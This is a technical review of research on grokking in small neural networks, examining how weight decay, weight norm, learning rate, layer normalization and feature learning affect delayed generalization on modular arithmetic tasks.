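Kim trained a network with 6,528 weights on addition modulo 17, using 158 pairs, which left 3,842 directions in weight space unconstrained. The network fitted its training pairs by about step 400 and reached 90% test accuracy at about step 10,500. Kim computed the unconstrained directions at step 2,000, held them fixed, and tracked the part of the weights along those that affected held-out pairs. If the linear theory applied, this part would shrink at a rate that matched the final fall in test loss, but it shrank several times more slowly. Kim concludes that the directions had turned substantially during grokking,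 which is a sign of feature learning. This was a single run, but it counts against treating the network as a linear model for the whole delay.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) recomputed the directions at every checkpoint and measured q, the length of the weight vector's unconstrained part. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 with nine learning rules, three runs each. Some rules followed the gradient of the loss, and others replaced it or added something to it. By epoch 300, all 27 networks had fitted their training pairs but still got every held-out pair wrong. The networks that would later grok already had a q of 22.0 or less, and those that would only memorize had 27.7 or more. The total norm did not separate the two groups, because it was as high as 42.2 among the future grokkers and as low as 41.3 among the memorizers.

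This is what the linear models would lead one to expect. Decay shrinks the unconstrained part, but a learning signal that is not a true gradient can push on those directions too and keep the weights there large. However, each rule either grokked in all three runs or in none, so q might simply have identified the rule. Sager and colleagues therefore varied one setting at a time within a rule. With ordinary gradients and Adam, they varied the weight decay:

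| Weight decay | q at epoch 300 | q at epoch 750 | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 25.0 | 13.4 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.003 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |

The runs with a decay of 0.0001 had a larger q at epoch 300 than some networks that never generalized. Networks trained with one of the memorizing rules, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, had an average q of 28.5 at that point. By epoch 750 their q had fallen only to 27.6, while q in the runs with a decay of 0.0001 had dropped to 22.9. An early reading of q does not show how fast q is falling or whether it will stop. Similarly, in the two-weight model, knowing that w₂ = 5 at some moment is not enough to predict the outcome without also knowing the decay.

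They also varied the strength of a rule that adds a constant push to the gradient. As the push weakened, the average q at epoch 300 fell from 48.8 to 18.6 and final test accuracy rose from 0% to 98%, which fits the weight-decay explanation. Again, no threshold in q separated the runs that grokked from those that didn't, since one run grokked with a q of 24.9 and another failed to with 18.6. Some of that overlap may come from the cut-offs used to define grokking. A run counted only if it fitted every training pair and passed 95% test accuracy at least 500 epochs later, and the run that failed at 18.6 was one of a group of five whose test accuracy averaged 98%.

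In any case, q may not have a common threshold. It includes weight in directions that don't affect predictions on any input, such as the third weight attached to an input that is always zero, and networks trained with different rules could have different amounts of such weight. It also counts a direction that barely affects held-out answers as much as one that changes many of them.

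## How weight decay drives feature learning after the training data are fitted

In a linear model, weight decay can only shrink weights that the training data do not determine. In a network whose features can change, decay may also cause the network to generalize by ending lazy training. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is why decay so often helps networks grok, although their account of grokking does not require decay.

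### Trading decay against the output multiplier

"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" varied the weight decay and output multiplier of the modular addition transformer from Nanda and colleagues. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the network generalized after a long delay. Raising the decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising the multiplier to 1.4 brought it back. The paper's interpretation is that strong decay makes the features change immediately, while a larger multiplier makes the network lazier, so it resists that change.

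However, the learning rate may confound this result, as in their multiplier sweep. If they also divided the learning rate by α² here, the three runs compare as follows, where η₀ is its value at α = 1.

| Multiplier α | Weight decay | Long delay | Learning rate | Decay per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | yes | 4η₀ | 4η₀ |
| 0.5 | 5 | no | 4η₀ | 20η₀ |
| 1.4 | 5 | yes | 0.5η₀ | 2.6η₀ |

The third run then had less decay per step than the first, so the delay could have returned even if laziness had no effect.

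Kumar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which they call speculative. Lazy training requires coordinated weight changes that alter the output but not the NTK. Weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of its role, which should disrupt this coordination. They also cite a result from *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) that under weight decay the NTK keeps changing at a rate proportional to the decay. If the lazy phase ends once the NTK has changed enough, doubling the decay should halve the grokking delay, which roughly matches experiments on modular addition.

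### A kernel that only shrinks

The theorem of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari does not show that decay produces new features. It concerns infinitely wide homogeneous networks of degree D (written L in earlier sections), whose kernel K changes as

dK/dt = −2(D − 1)λK

Every entry of the kernel shrinks by the same factor, so the kernel's eigenvectors stay fixed. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the kernel falls to about 14% of its initial size in 100 time units. But a network that learned one pattern 800 times faster than another at the start still learns it 800 times faster. In the first phase of Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the kernel also shrinks while the features stay fixed.

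In the infinitely wide network, features never change. The kernel eventually becomes too weak to counteract weight decay, and the output falls to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. It followed the theory until after its training loss reached its minimum, but its output did not then fall to zero. They attribute the difference to the network's finite width.

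*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) presents a theory in which a parameter sets how strongly a wide network learns features. If the parameter is zero, weight decay drives the kernel and the output to zero. If it is positive, the network settles at a solution with a nonzero output, and the influence of its initial weights on that solution fades exponentially. Weight decay therefore removes the initial features but can't build new ones on its own.

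Not every kind of regularization ends lazy training. *A note on regularised NTK dynamics with an application to PAC-Bayesian training* (2023) analyses a penalty that keeps an infinitely wide network close to its initial state, and finds that the NTK stays constant. Ordinary weight decay differs because it pulls the weights towards zero, away from the initial values around which the linear approximation holds.

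### The error that decay leaves

Pracher and colleagues propose that the training error left by decay builds the new features. Their theory covers homogeneous networks trained with squared error and a penalty on the squared weights. Let r = f − y be the error on the training outputs. Decay alone would shrink the output at the rate Dλ, and the loss gradient pushes the output back towards its target at a rate set by the kernel. Together they give

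dr/dt = −(K + Dλ)r − Dλy

where the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If the kernel stays fixed, the error settles where the two effects balance. In a direction where the kernel has eigenvalue Λ, the fraction of the target that the network fails to reproduce is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

The table uses D = 2 and λ = 0.01.

| Kernel eigenvalue Λ | Fraction of the target left as error | Time scale for settling |
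|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 48 |

The network can still classify every training example correctly, because the correct class only needs to have the largest output. The remaining error is in the patterns that the current features represent poorly.

The fixed-kernel assumption is least accurate in these directions. Decay alone shrinks the kernel on a time scale of 1/(2λ), which is 50 here. At Λ = 0.01 the error takes 33 time units to settle, so the kernel changes appreciably before then. The formula still shows which directions will accumulate error, but its values for weak directions are rough approximations.

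### How the error strengthens the kernel

To follow the kernel itself, Pracher and colleagues pick one direction that matters for the task. In modular addition this is a periodic pattern of a single frequency. Let Λ now be the kernel's strength in that direction, r the error along it and y > 0 the target along it. For a network with one hidden layer, their reduced equations are

dr/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2λ)r − 2λy

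dΛ/dt ≈ −ar − 2λΛ

The number a measures how much correcting the error also strengthens the kernel. After the data are fitted, the error r is negative because weight decay keeps the output below its target. If a is positive, the term −ar then makes the kernel grow, while −2λΛ shrinks it.

The model f = uv shows where such a coupling comes from. Its kernel is u² + v², which changes at the rate −4fr − 2λ(u² + v²), so a is 4f. This is positive whenever the output has the right sign, and nearly constant once the model has fitted its target. For larger networks, Pracher and colleagues have to make three assumptions that homogeneity does not guarantee: a stays positive and changes slowly compared with the error, the chosen pattern stays close to an eigenvector of the kernel with most of the error along it, and other patterns interfere only weakly.

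If the error settles quickly at its balance for the current kernel, the two equations reduce to one:

dΛ/dt = 2λ[ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

A direction with no target (y = 0) fades. A direction with a target approaches the strength √(λ² + ay) − λ, from below if the kernel starts weak. Suppose ay = 1 and generalization requires Λ to grow from 0.1 to 0.9. This takes about 44 time units at λ = 0.01 and about 416 at λ = 0.001, because weaker decay leaves less error to drive the growth.

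Without weight decay, the error would vanish and growth would stop. But the growth term depends only on the size of the error. Kumar and colleagues' networks that grokked without decay were still fitting their targets, so the remaining error could have changed their features through the same process.

In the theory, a smooth change in the kernel can also produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Each held-out answer becomes correct when the right output's score passes that of the highest-scoring wrong output. If many answers reach that point at similar values of Λ, accuracy jumps even though Λ grows steadily.

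### The grids of trained networks

Pracher and colleagues first looked for the growing pattern in a network with 256 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 97. They grouped the kernel's entries by the answers to the training pairs. Periodic structure in the grouped kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. However, they had normalized the kernel, so the measurement shows that task-relevant directions became stronger relative to others, whereas the reduced equations describe growth in absolute strength.

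They then trained a similar network on addition modulo 23 at 84 learning rates (η) and 90 decay strengths (λ), for 7,560 runs of 24,000 steps each. The networks only memorized at weak decay and low learning rates, but grokked beyond a boundary in the grid. Along the weak-decay part of that boundary, the learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the decay strength. Among runs that grokked, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ).

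The theory also predicts two upper limits on weight decay. If decay exceeds 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ in the optimizer's units (about 3.0 in the units of the equations above), the kernel cannot grow strong enough for the network to generalize, and if it exceeds 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ (about 3.5), the network cannot fit its training data.

These numbers are weak tests of the theory because its constants were fitted to the grid. The researchers chose four constants to match the boundary between memorizing and grokking, including one that makes the kernel change 25 times more slowly than the reduced equation implies. The first limit follows from these constants and coincides with the largest decay used to fit them. The second is the value that best separates runs that fitted their data from runs that did not. On a logarithmic plot, the weak-decay boundary has a slope of −1.17, compared with −0.90 for the theory's curve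 and −1 for exact inverse proportionality. With the fitted constants, the task-relevant strength grows by only 0.03% before generalization. Pracher and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measurement, but it means the grid gives no evidence of a large increase.

A second grid with a similar layout contained 1,890 small transformers, trained for 60,000 steps by plain gradient descent on the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the right answers. Transformers like these are not homogeneous, so the theorem does not apply, yet their time to generalize was again roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). This makes the timing rule more general, but it also suggests that it does not depend on the details of the theory.

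A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, giving both networks in each pair the same initial weights and training data. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its normalized kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. Both then trained on the same objective. On average, held-out accuracy passed 50% at about step 13,500 with the early penalty and step 20,200 without it.

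Early changes to the kernel can therefore make generalization happen sooner, even if the penalty is removed long before then. But the teacher's kernel also contains information about which answers are related, which the student would otherwise have to discover. The paper reports no weight norms, so the penalty may also have changed the norms.

### An earlier theory with a lazy first stage

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, finds a similar role for weight decay by analyzing the gradient reaching the hidden layer of a two-layer network. In the first of three stages, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's nearly random features. In the second, each hidden unit learns a feature independently of the others. In the third, the units interact, so similar units move apart and the gradient concentrates on features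 the network has not yet learned.

The second stage needs a gradient that carries information about the labels. When decay is weak and the output layer has settled, this gradient is proportional to the decay strength λ, so Tian describes decay as the learning rate for features. Without decay, the gradient would fall to zero once the network fitted the training data perfectly. Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 40% of the addition table modulo 71. In averages over 15 runs, the networks grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without decay.

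Such a gradient can also arise without decay. If the output layer starts with small weights, a signal about the labels reaches the hidden layer while the output layer is still fitting, so the network can generalize early without decay. If it starts with large weights, their noise hides this early signal, and the network depends on the later one that decay maintains. Tian also started the output layer at zero, which sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in some deeper networks. Tian therefore calls decay sufficient but not necessary for feature learning.

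A small output layer lowers the weight norm and makes training less lazy, so it should help under both accounts. Tian's explanation is more specific than either because it depends on how soon a useful gradient reaches the hidden layer. The lazy stage is also less of an obstacle in this explanation, because a network with a large output layer has to fit the data with random features before its hidden layer receives any useful signal.

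Tian cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a multiplier above 1 speeds up grokking, but they found the opposite. Tian's derivation is closer to the result of Singh and colleagues, who found that a larger multiplier made a transformer with a fixed learning rate generalize earlier.

### Why the timing cannot decide

Both theories predict a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, but so do most rival theories. Once a network has fitted its data, the gradient of the training loss mainly counteracts changes that would worsen the fit. If weight decay causes the remaining change, each step adds to it by an amount proportional to ηλ. Halving ηλ then doubles the number of steps before the network generalizes, regardless of what has to build up or fade first.

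The slow quantity could be the total norm, as in *Omnigrok*, or the norm at which Lyu and colleagues' networks leave the lazy phase. In the linear models of Xu and colleagues and Kim, it is the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain. Kim also measured the delay in a network that learned modular addition and found that the delay was almost exactly proportional to the value from linear theory, with a slope of 1.01 on a logarithmic plot. The network's features changed direction substantially during the delay, so even a precise match with linear theory does not show that the features stayed fixed.

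Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, does not help much either. Kim shows that the time scale becomes (1 − β)/(ηλ) with momentum β when decay is included in the loss, which is ten times shorter at β = 0.9. If decay acts directly on the weights instead, the time scale stays at about 1/(ηλ). A slowly growing kernel should follow the same pattern, because momentum amplifies whatever passes through the gradient.

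The rule holds even for training that nobody would call grokking. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained several kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the number of steps needed to come within half a percentage point of the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/(ηλ) as ηλ varied over six orders of magnitude.

The length of the delay does not distinguish the two accounts either. In the transformer grid, networks that grokked typically passed 80% held-out accuracy when ηλ times the number of steps was about 0.92. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights to 40% of their initial size in that time. A supporter of the weight-norm account could say that the norm had by then become small enough for the network to generalize, while Pracher and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the kernel needed to reorganize.

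### Whether the falling norm contributes

A stronger kernel leaves less error to drive feature learning. A network with large initial weights has a very strong kernel, so its features can barely change until the weight norm has fallen. Shrinking the weights therefore helps feature learning, even though the term −2λΛ in the reduced equations weakens the kernel in every direction, including the useful one.

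The two-input network from the discussion of Lyu and colleagues' theorem shows this in numbers, again with initial weights of 100 and a decay of 0.001. Only the first input matters for the right answer. Since the output is Σ(uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = 4 Σ (uₖ² + vₖ²) xₖx′ₖ

so uₖ² + vₖ² is the kernel's strength for input k, up to the factor of 4. The two strengths add up to the squared weight norm.

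| Time | Weight norm | Strength for input 1 | Strength for input 2 | Ratio | Error left by decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after the fit | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.00000002 |
| 2,303 | 20.0 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.000002 |
| 4,605 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |
| 5,756 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 0.0005 |
| 6,908 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.7 | 0.0005 |
| 9,210 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.0005 |

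At first the kernel only shrinks, as in Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's theorem, because the error is far too small to change the kernel's proportions. The error grows about 10,000-fold as the norm falls from 200 to 2, and only then is it large enough to reshape the features much. From time 5,756, the strength for the useful input rises while the strength for the other input keeps fading, as Pracher and colleagues describe. The norm falls by only another 10% after that time.

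In this network, the falling norm therefore raises the error until the error is large enough to change the features. The reduced equations omit this effect if one holds their constants fixed. They then predict that larger initial weights shorten the delay, because larger weights strengthen the kernel in every direction, but experiments usually find a longer delay. Pracher and colleagues used weights of ordinary size, which may need to shrink much less.

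Boursier and colleagues attribute late generalization to the falling norm itself. For squared error and very weak decay, their explanation and that of Pracher and colleagues describe the same motion. The loss gradient that preserves the fit during the drift exists only because a small training error remains, and the same error reshapes the kernel. In this limit, norm reduction and feature learning are not separate effects of decay, as reading (c) supposes. The features change as the weights move towards a solution that fits the data with a smaller norm.

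The fall in the weight norm can be a poor measure of how much a network is learning, as in Lin and Wang's runs, where the norm hardly changed during the plateau. When the norm is level under weight decay, the loss gradient must be pushing the weights outwards about as strongly as decay pulls them in. The training error that produces this gradient can keep changing the features while the norm hardly changes.

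## Holding the weight norm fixed during training

With weight decay on, the norm and the features usually change together, so an ordinary run cannot show how much the norm itself contributes to grokking. Several groups have therefore held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights to a chosen value of it after every training step. Training then changes only the direction of the weight vector, and weight decay has almost no effect.

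### A theorem that the norm must fall

According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a network held at a fixed norm should never grok. The paper derives a formula for the time between memorizing and generalizing,

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(‖w_mem‖²/‖w_post‖²)

up to a constant factor. Here w_mem is the weight vector at memorization, w_post is the one after generalization, and γ is the fraction of the squared norm that the network loses per step. *Omnigrok*'s formula has the same form. The paper also presents a theorem that, under weight decay, a network can grok only if its norm is larger at memorization than after generalization.

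The proof assumes that the loss gradient vanishes once the network has fitted its training data. Apart from noise, only weight decay then changes the weights, so the norm can only fall, and a network that memorizes below the norm of the generalizing solution can never reach that norm. But weight decay alone shrinks the weight vector without changing its direction, which leaves every answer of a homogeneous network unchanged. The proof omits the small remaining gradient, which changes the direction of the weights and can also keep the norm constant or increase it.

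The evidence for the formula is mixed. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of it to one set of runs and predicted the delays of 26 others with an average error of 17.7%, although those delays differed by up to 41-fold. But the 26 runs varied only in learning rate and weight decay, and most theories of grokking predict the same dependence on those two settings. The formula also makes the delay proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio, but when the researchers fitted that relation as a power law, the exponent was −0.91 instead of 1, and the ratio explained only 8% of the variation.

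The same paper reports an experiment that seems to confirm the theorem. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the pairs. In three normal runs, the norm was about 109 at memorization and had fallen to about 48 when the network generalized, after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. In three other runs, Truong and colleagues froze the norm at its memorization value, and none of the networks generalized within 30,000 steps. Three runs with weight decay switched off at memorization also failed to generalize.

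They also tracked the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorization. The angle had reached about 47° when the normal runs generalized, but stopped at about 13° in the frozen runs and 10° in the runs without decay. They conclude that grokking requires both a smaller norm and a large enough change in the weights' direction. But the runs were limited to 30,000 steps, so networks that hadn't generalized by then might only have needed longer. They also tested only one frozen norm, which was more than twice the usual norm at grokking.

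### Holding the norm at different levels

A month later, several of the same researchers tried a range of norms. Truong and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units on addition modulo 59, using AdamW and 40% of the pairs. Without clamping, the network generalized when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. In the clamped runs, they held the norm at fixed values between 0.85 and 1.30 times that level by multiplying all the weight matrices by a common factor after every step. Each clamped run had the same initial weights and training pairs as an unclamped run. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy, from 16 runs per cell. The last column gives the time at the lowest learning rate divided by the time at the highest.

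| Held norm, relative to usual | Norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | Speed-up from eightfold learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 | 1.7 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 | 1.7 |

The networks grokked at every fixed norm tested. A few runs at the highest norm had not generalized after 30,000 steps, but all the networks did when the researchers repeated that setting with a longer limit. The same group had earlier concluded from runs limited to 20,000 steps that a high norm prevents grokking. So a network can grok without its norm falling, and no particular norm is necessary within this range.

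The time to generalize grew roughly as e^(αρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. A finer sweep of nine norms between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual one gave α = 7.6, so a norm 10% higher more than doubles the time. If the same law applied to the transformer with the frozen norm, holding it at 2.3 times its usual norm would increase the time to generalize more than 10,000-fold. That network was different and the law does not extend to norms that high, but the estimate shows why failing to generalize within 30,000 steps is weak evidence that the network never would.

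The exponential held only over a narrow range. At 1.30 times the usual norm, networks generalized in about 70% of the predicted time for modulus 59 and 39% for modulus 41. The fitted α fell only slightly, from 7.9 to 7.1, across four moduli from 41 to 71. For modulus 31, the network did not generalize in time at 0.85 times its usual norm, perhaps because the weights were too small to form the solution. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* compared the exponential with a power law for five moduli. The exponential fitted better for four, and the two almost tied for the fifth.

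That paper fits the curve only up to 1.15 times the usual norm, because rounding errors in the softmax interfere at higher norms. The flattening at 1.30 may therefore be partly due to these errors.

Truong and colleagues also asked whether holding the norm differs from changing the weight decay. When the norm was free to change, networks with stronger decay generalized sooner and at smaller norms, and the runs held at low norms followed the same relation. They argue that the slow runs at high norms are different, because no weight decay could keep a network at norms of 63 to 71. But they compared only decays of 1 and above, and their free runs with a decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few of many input bits, they found that holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay.

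### Changing the norm once

Changing the weight norm once had little effect on the time to generalize. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm at grokking, and then trained without constraining the norm, the time stayed within about 15% of that of an ordinary run. Shrinking just one group of weights once by 20% changed the time by at most about 3%. But holding the norm at 0.90 to 1.15 times the usual value throughout training changed the time 7.3-fold.

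Starting with a low weight norm did not help either. The norm rose during memorization, then fell towards its usual value, and the network generalized at about the usual time. This suggests that the fixed-norm transformer in *Omnigrok* generalized early mainly because its weights were continually rescaled, not because they started small. The result is also a problem for an account in which the network's initial laziness sets the delay, because smaller initial weights should have made training less lazy.

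The transformer experiment on addition modulo 97 included a similar test. Truong and colleagues shrank all the weights by 10% at memorization and then continued training as normal. By their fitted formula, this should have made grokking happen about 420 steps earlier. Over three pairs of runs, it happened a median of 80 steps later, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. The formula assumes that the norm at memorization determines how far weight decay must shrink the weights, but in these networks the loss gradient can quickly restore the norm removed by a single rescaling.

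Repeated rescaling could itself disturb training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* tests this by continuing the same partly trained network in several ways. The network trained freely to step 800, after it had memorized its data. Constant rescaling then held one copy at its current norm and another at a norm 15% higher. The copy with the higher norm took 3.4 times as long to generalize for modulus 59 and 3.3 times for modulus 97. Both copies underwent the same operation, so the difference must come from their different norms.

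### Update size relative to the weights

Lyle and colleagues instead argue that large weights delay grokking by lowering the effective learning rate, which is the size of updates relative to the weights. For Adam this rate is η/‖w‖, where η is the learning rate. For plain gradient descent, in a network whose output does not depend on the length of its weight vector, it is η/‖w‖² because the gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. In their simplified calculation for such a network, a random update that turns a hidden layer's output by 0.57° turns it by only 0.37° when the weights are 1.53 times larger.

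Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer without layer normalization for a million steps on 20% of the addition table modulo 117. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, and in one version they periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds. Networks without rescaling needed strong weight decay to do so, and for them the learning rate mattered more than the decay. Lyle and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on updates large enough, relative to the weights, to change the features.

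The researchers could also control when grokking began. They first trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it while keeping the weight norm nearly constant. The networks generalized when the rate was raised to 0.01, which changed which hidden units were active, but not when it was raised to 0.001, which changed the active units little. This is good evidence that a network can begin to learn features late without a fall in its total weight norm.

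### Comparing the norm with the learning rate

The clamp study varied the norm and the learning rate separately, so it can test whether the effective learning rate explains the effect of the norm. The highest held norm was 1.53 times the lowest, so under Adam the effective learning rate was lower by a factor of 1.53. At a learning rate of 0.001, the time to generalize was 19 times longer at the highest norm than at the lowest. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. If that relation is a power law, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1.53 should lengthen the time by only 10–30%.

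Two cells in the table support the same conclusion without any fitting. The networks with a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times higher than those with a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. They still took 11 times as long to generalize. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm is the main influence on when the networks generalize and the learning rate is a secondary one.

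The learning rate mattered surprisingly little, since steps eight times larger might be expected to bring generalization about eight times sooner. Part of the reason may be that Adam divides each gradient by a running average, which at the study's settings takes about 2,000 steps to fall by a factor of e, whatever the learning rate. If large scores make the gradient shrink quickly, Adam's steps stay small until the average has shrunk too. This would fit the table, where the learning rate mattered least at the two highest norms.

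The effective learning rate fully describes the effect of the norm only if the network's output does not depend on the length of its weight vector. The clamped network had no layer normalization, so larger weights also gave larger scores. Its embedding, hidden and output weights are applied in sequence, so multiplying all of them by 1.53 multiplies the scores by roughly 1.53³, or 3.6, which makes the softmax saturate sooner.

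In experiments that held the norm 15% too high, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* divided the scores by a constant to return them to their usual size. This removed most of the delay, but the networks still took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long to grok as those at the usual norm. A 15% lower effective learning rate could explain only part of the remaining delay, even if the time to grok were inversely proportional to that rate.

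Lyle and colleagues did not separate these effects in their first experiment. Rescaling the weights to their initial norm kept the effective learning rate from falling, but it also limited the growth of the scores. They held the norm at only one value, so a supporter of the weight-norm account could attribute the early generalization to either effect. Their experiments show that relative update size can control feature learning, but the clamp study shows that it cannot explain most of the norm's effect in a network without normalization.

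### What layer normalization changes

Enlarging the weights just before a layer normalization has almost no effect on the output. Truong and colleagues compared one-layer attention networks with and without layer normalization. Without it, the weight norm affected the time to generalize even more than in the first network. The median time was 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times.

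With layer normalization, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm changed the time to grokking by a factor of about two at most. In runs where the norm was not held fixed, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% with the amount of training data, but the norm of the output weights varied by only 3–5%. The output weights come after the last normalization, so they still determine the size of the scores. The total norm also includes many weights whose norm hardly affects the output, though their norm still affects how fast their direction changes.

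This complicates the experiment that froze the norm at 109, because that transformer used layer normalization. Freezing the norm may have kept the output weights large, kept the effective learning rate of the other weights low, or both. Either effect could explain why the weight vector turned by only 13°, and the total norm isn't enough to tell them apart.

Layer normalization also produced an exception to Lyle and colleagues' main result. When they added it to their transformer and kept rescaling the weights, the network did not generalize, even at high effective learning rates. They trace the failure to attention, the part of a transformer that uses a softmax to set how much each position draws on the others. Layer normalization made the inputs to attention much larger than usual, so the softmax gave nearly all the attention to a few positions and became hard to train. Rescaling prevented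 training from correcting this by shrinking the weights that feed the softmax.

Applying weight decay to the scale parameters, which set the size of the normalized outputs, restored grokking. The networks in which a higher learning rate triggered grokking also had this decay. So although the total weight norm stayed nearly constant in those runs, some internal quantities could still shrink. The scale that mattered was the size of the numbers entering a softmax, as it was at the output.

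In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) controlled the output scale by fixing the length of the network's hidden vectors instead of its weights. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with ten runs per setting and a limit of 50,000 steps. All ten networks generalized without weight decay, after 1,240 steps on average, when the hidden vectors had length 1, the output weights for each answer were normalized to length 1, and the scores were multiplied by 10. When the output weights could grow, no network with fixed-length hidden vectors generalized without weight decay.

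Fixing both lengths limits every score to between −10 and 10. With 113 possible answers, the score gap cannot exceed about 15.3, just below the 16.6 at which 32-bit arithmetic loses the gradient. This may explain why these networks did not need weight decay. In a related setting, all ten runs failed when standard layer normalization replaced the fixed hidden length. At the network's width of 128, layer normalization initially gives vectors about 11 times as long, so the scores can be much larger. Hampton and colleagues caution that their comparisons cannot separate the effect of the hidden vectors' geometry from that of the output's scale.

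### Whether a high norm makes training lazier

Holding the norm high might also delay grokking by making training lazier and so slowing feature learning, as the lazy-to-rich account would predict. In the clamped network, when the norm is 1.53 times larger, the relative change in the weights needed to change the scores by a given amount is roughly 3.6 times smaller.

The experiment that divided the scores by a constant cannot separate the effects of laziness and saturation, because the division acts as an output multiplier below 1, which makes both training less lazy and the softmax less saturated. With squared error, which avoids saturation, holding the norm 15% higher still made generalization take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. That is a larger slowdown than a 15% lower effective learning rate would suggest, so laziness could be part of the explanation there.

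The copies that continued from one saved state had the same first fit and the same features at step 800, yet the one with the higher norm took more than three times as long. A lazier initial fit cannot explain that difference, so if laziness is the cause, it has to act after the network has fitted its data. A high norm could still slow the later change in the features, but that is different from claiming that the delay depends on how lazily the network began.

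Truong and colleagues did not measure the neural tangent kernel, so the clamp study cannot confirm either possibility. They recorded accuracy, weight norms and how strongly the embedding weights concentrated on a few periodic patterns. In runs without the clamp, this concentration increased while the norm fell, but they present this only as a match in timing. To test for laziness, one could compare each clamped network with its linear approximation around the weights at the start of the clamp. If a high norm makes training lazy, that approximation should stay accurate for longer at high norms, including when the scores have their usual size.

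The angles in the frozen transformer suggest lazy training, since a network whose weights turn by only 13° has less opportunity to change its features. They don't prove it, because in the networks of Kunin and colleagues, small incoming weights could change direction and learn features while the whole weight vector moved only a short distance.

Truong and colleagues derive their angle threshold by treating the transformer as linear around its weights at memorization. If this approximation were accurate, the network would generalize with the features it already had at memorization. The derivation requires the approximation's error to be small compared with a typical score margin of about 800, but their upper bound on the error is about 1,450. The 47° angle is therefore better evidence of when these networks generalized than of whether their features stayed fixed.

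### The same norm with different features

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) kept the weight norm on its usual trajectory and interfered with the features instead. They measured the spectral entropy of the last hidden layer, which is 1 if the layer's outputs vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In ten transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, this entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time the networks generalized, after 14,360 steps on average.

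To slow the fall in entropy, they mixed 10% of another example's features into each example's features during training. The networks generalized after 19,420 steps on average. Because mixing could also have changed the norm, they ran 30 more networks with the same mixing and rescaled the weights so that their norm followed that of the normal runs. Of these networks, 28 generalized within 50,000 steps, taking 22,664 steps on average, 8,304 more than the normal runs.

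Networks with the same norm throughout training can therefore have very different delays. This fits the view that a network generalizes once its features are good enough, but does not show that falling entropy is the cause. Mixing gives the output layer features from an example with a different answer, which could slow learning in other ways. The researchers also found that fully connected networks could lose entropy without grokking.

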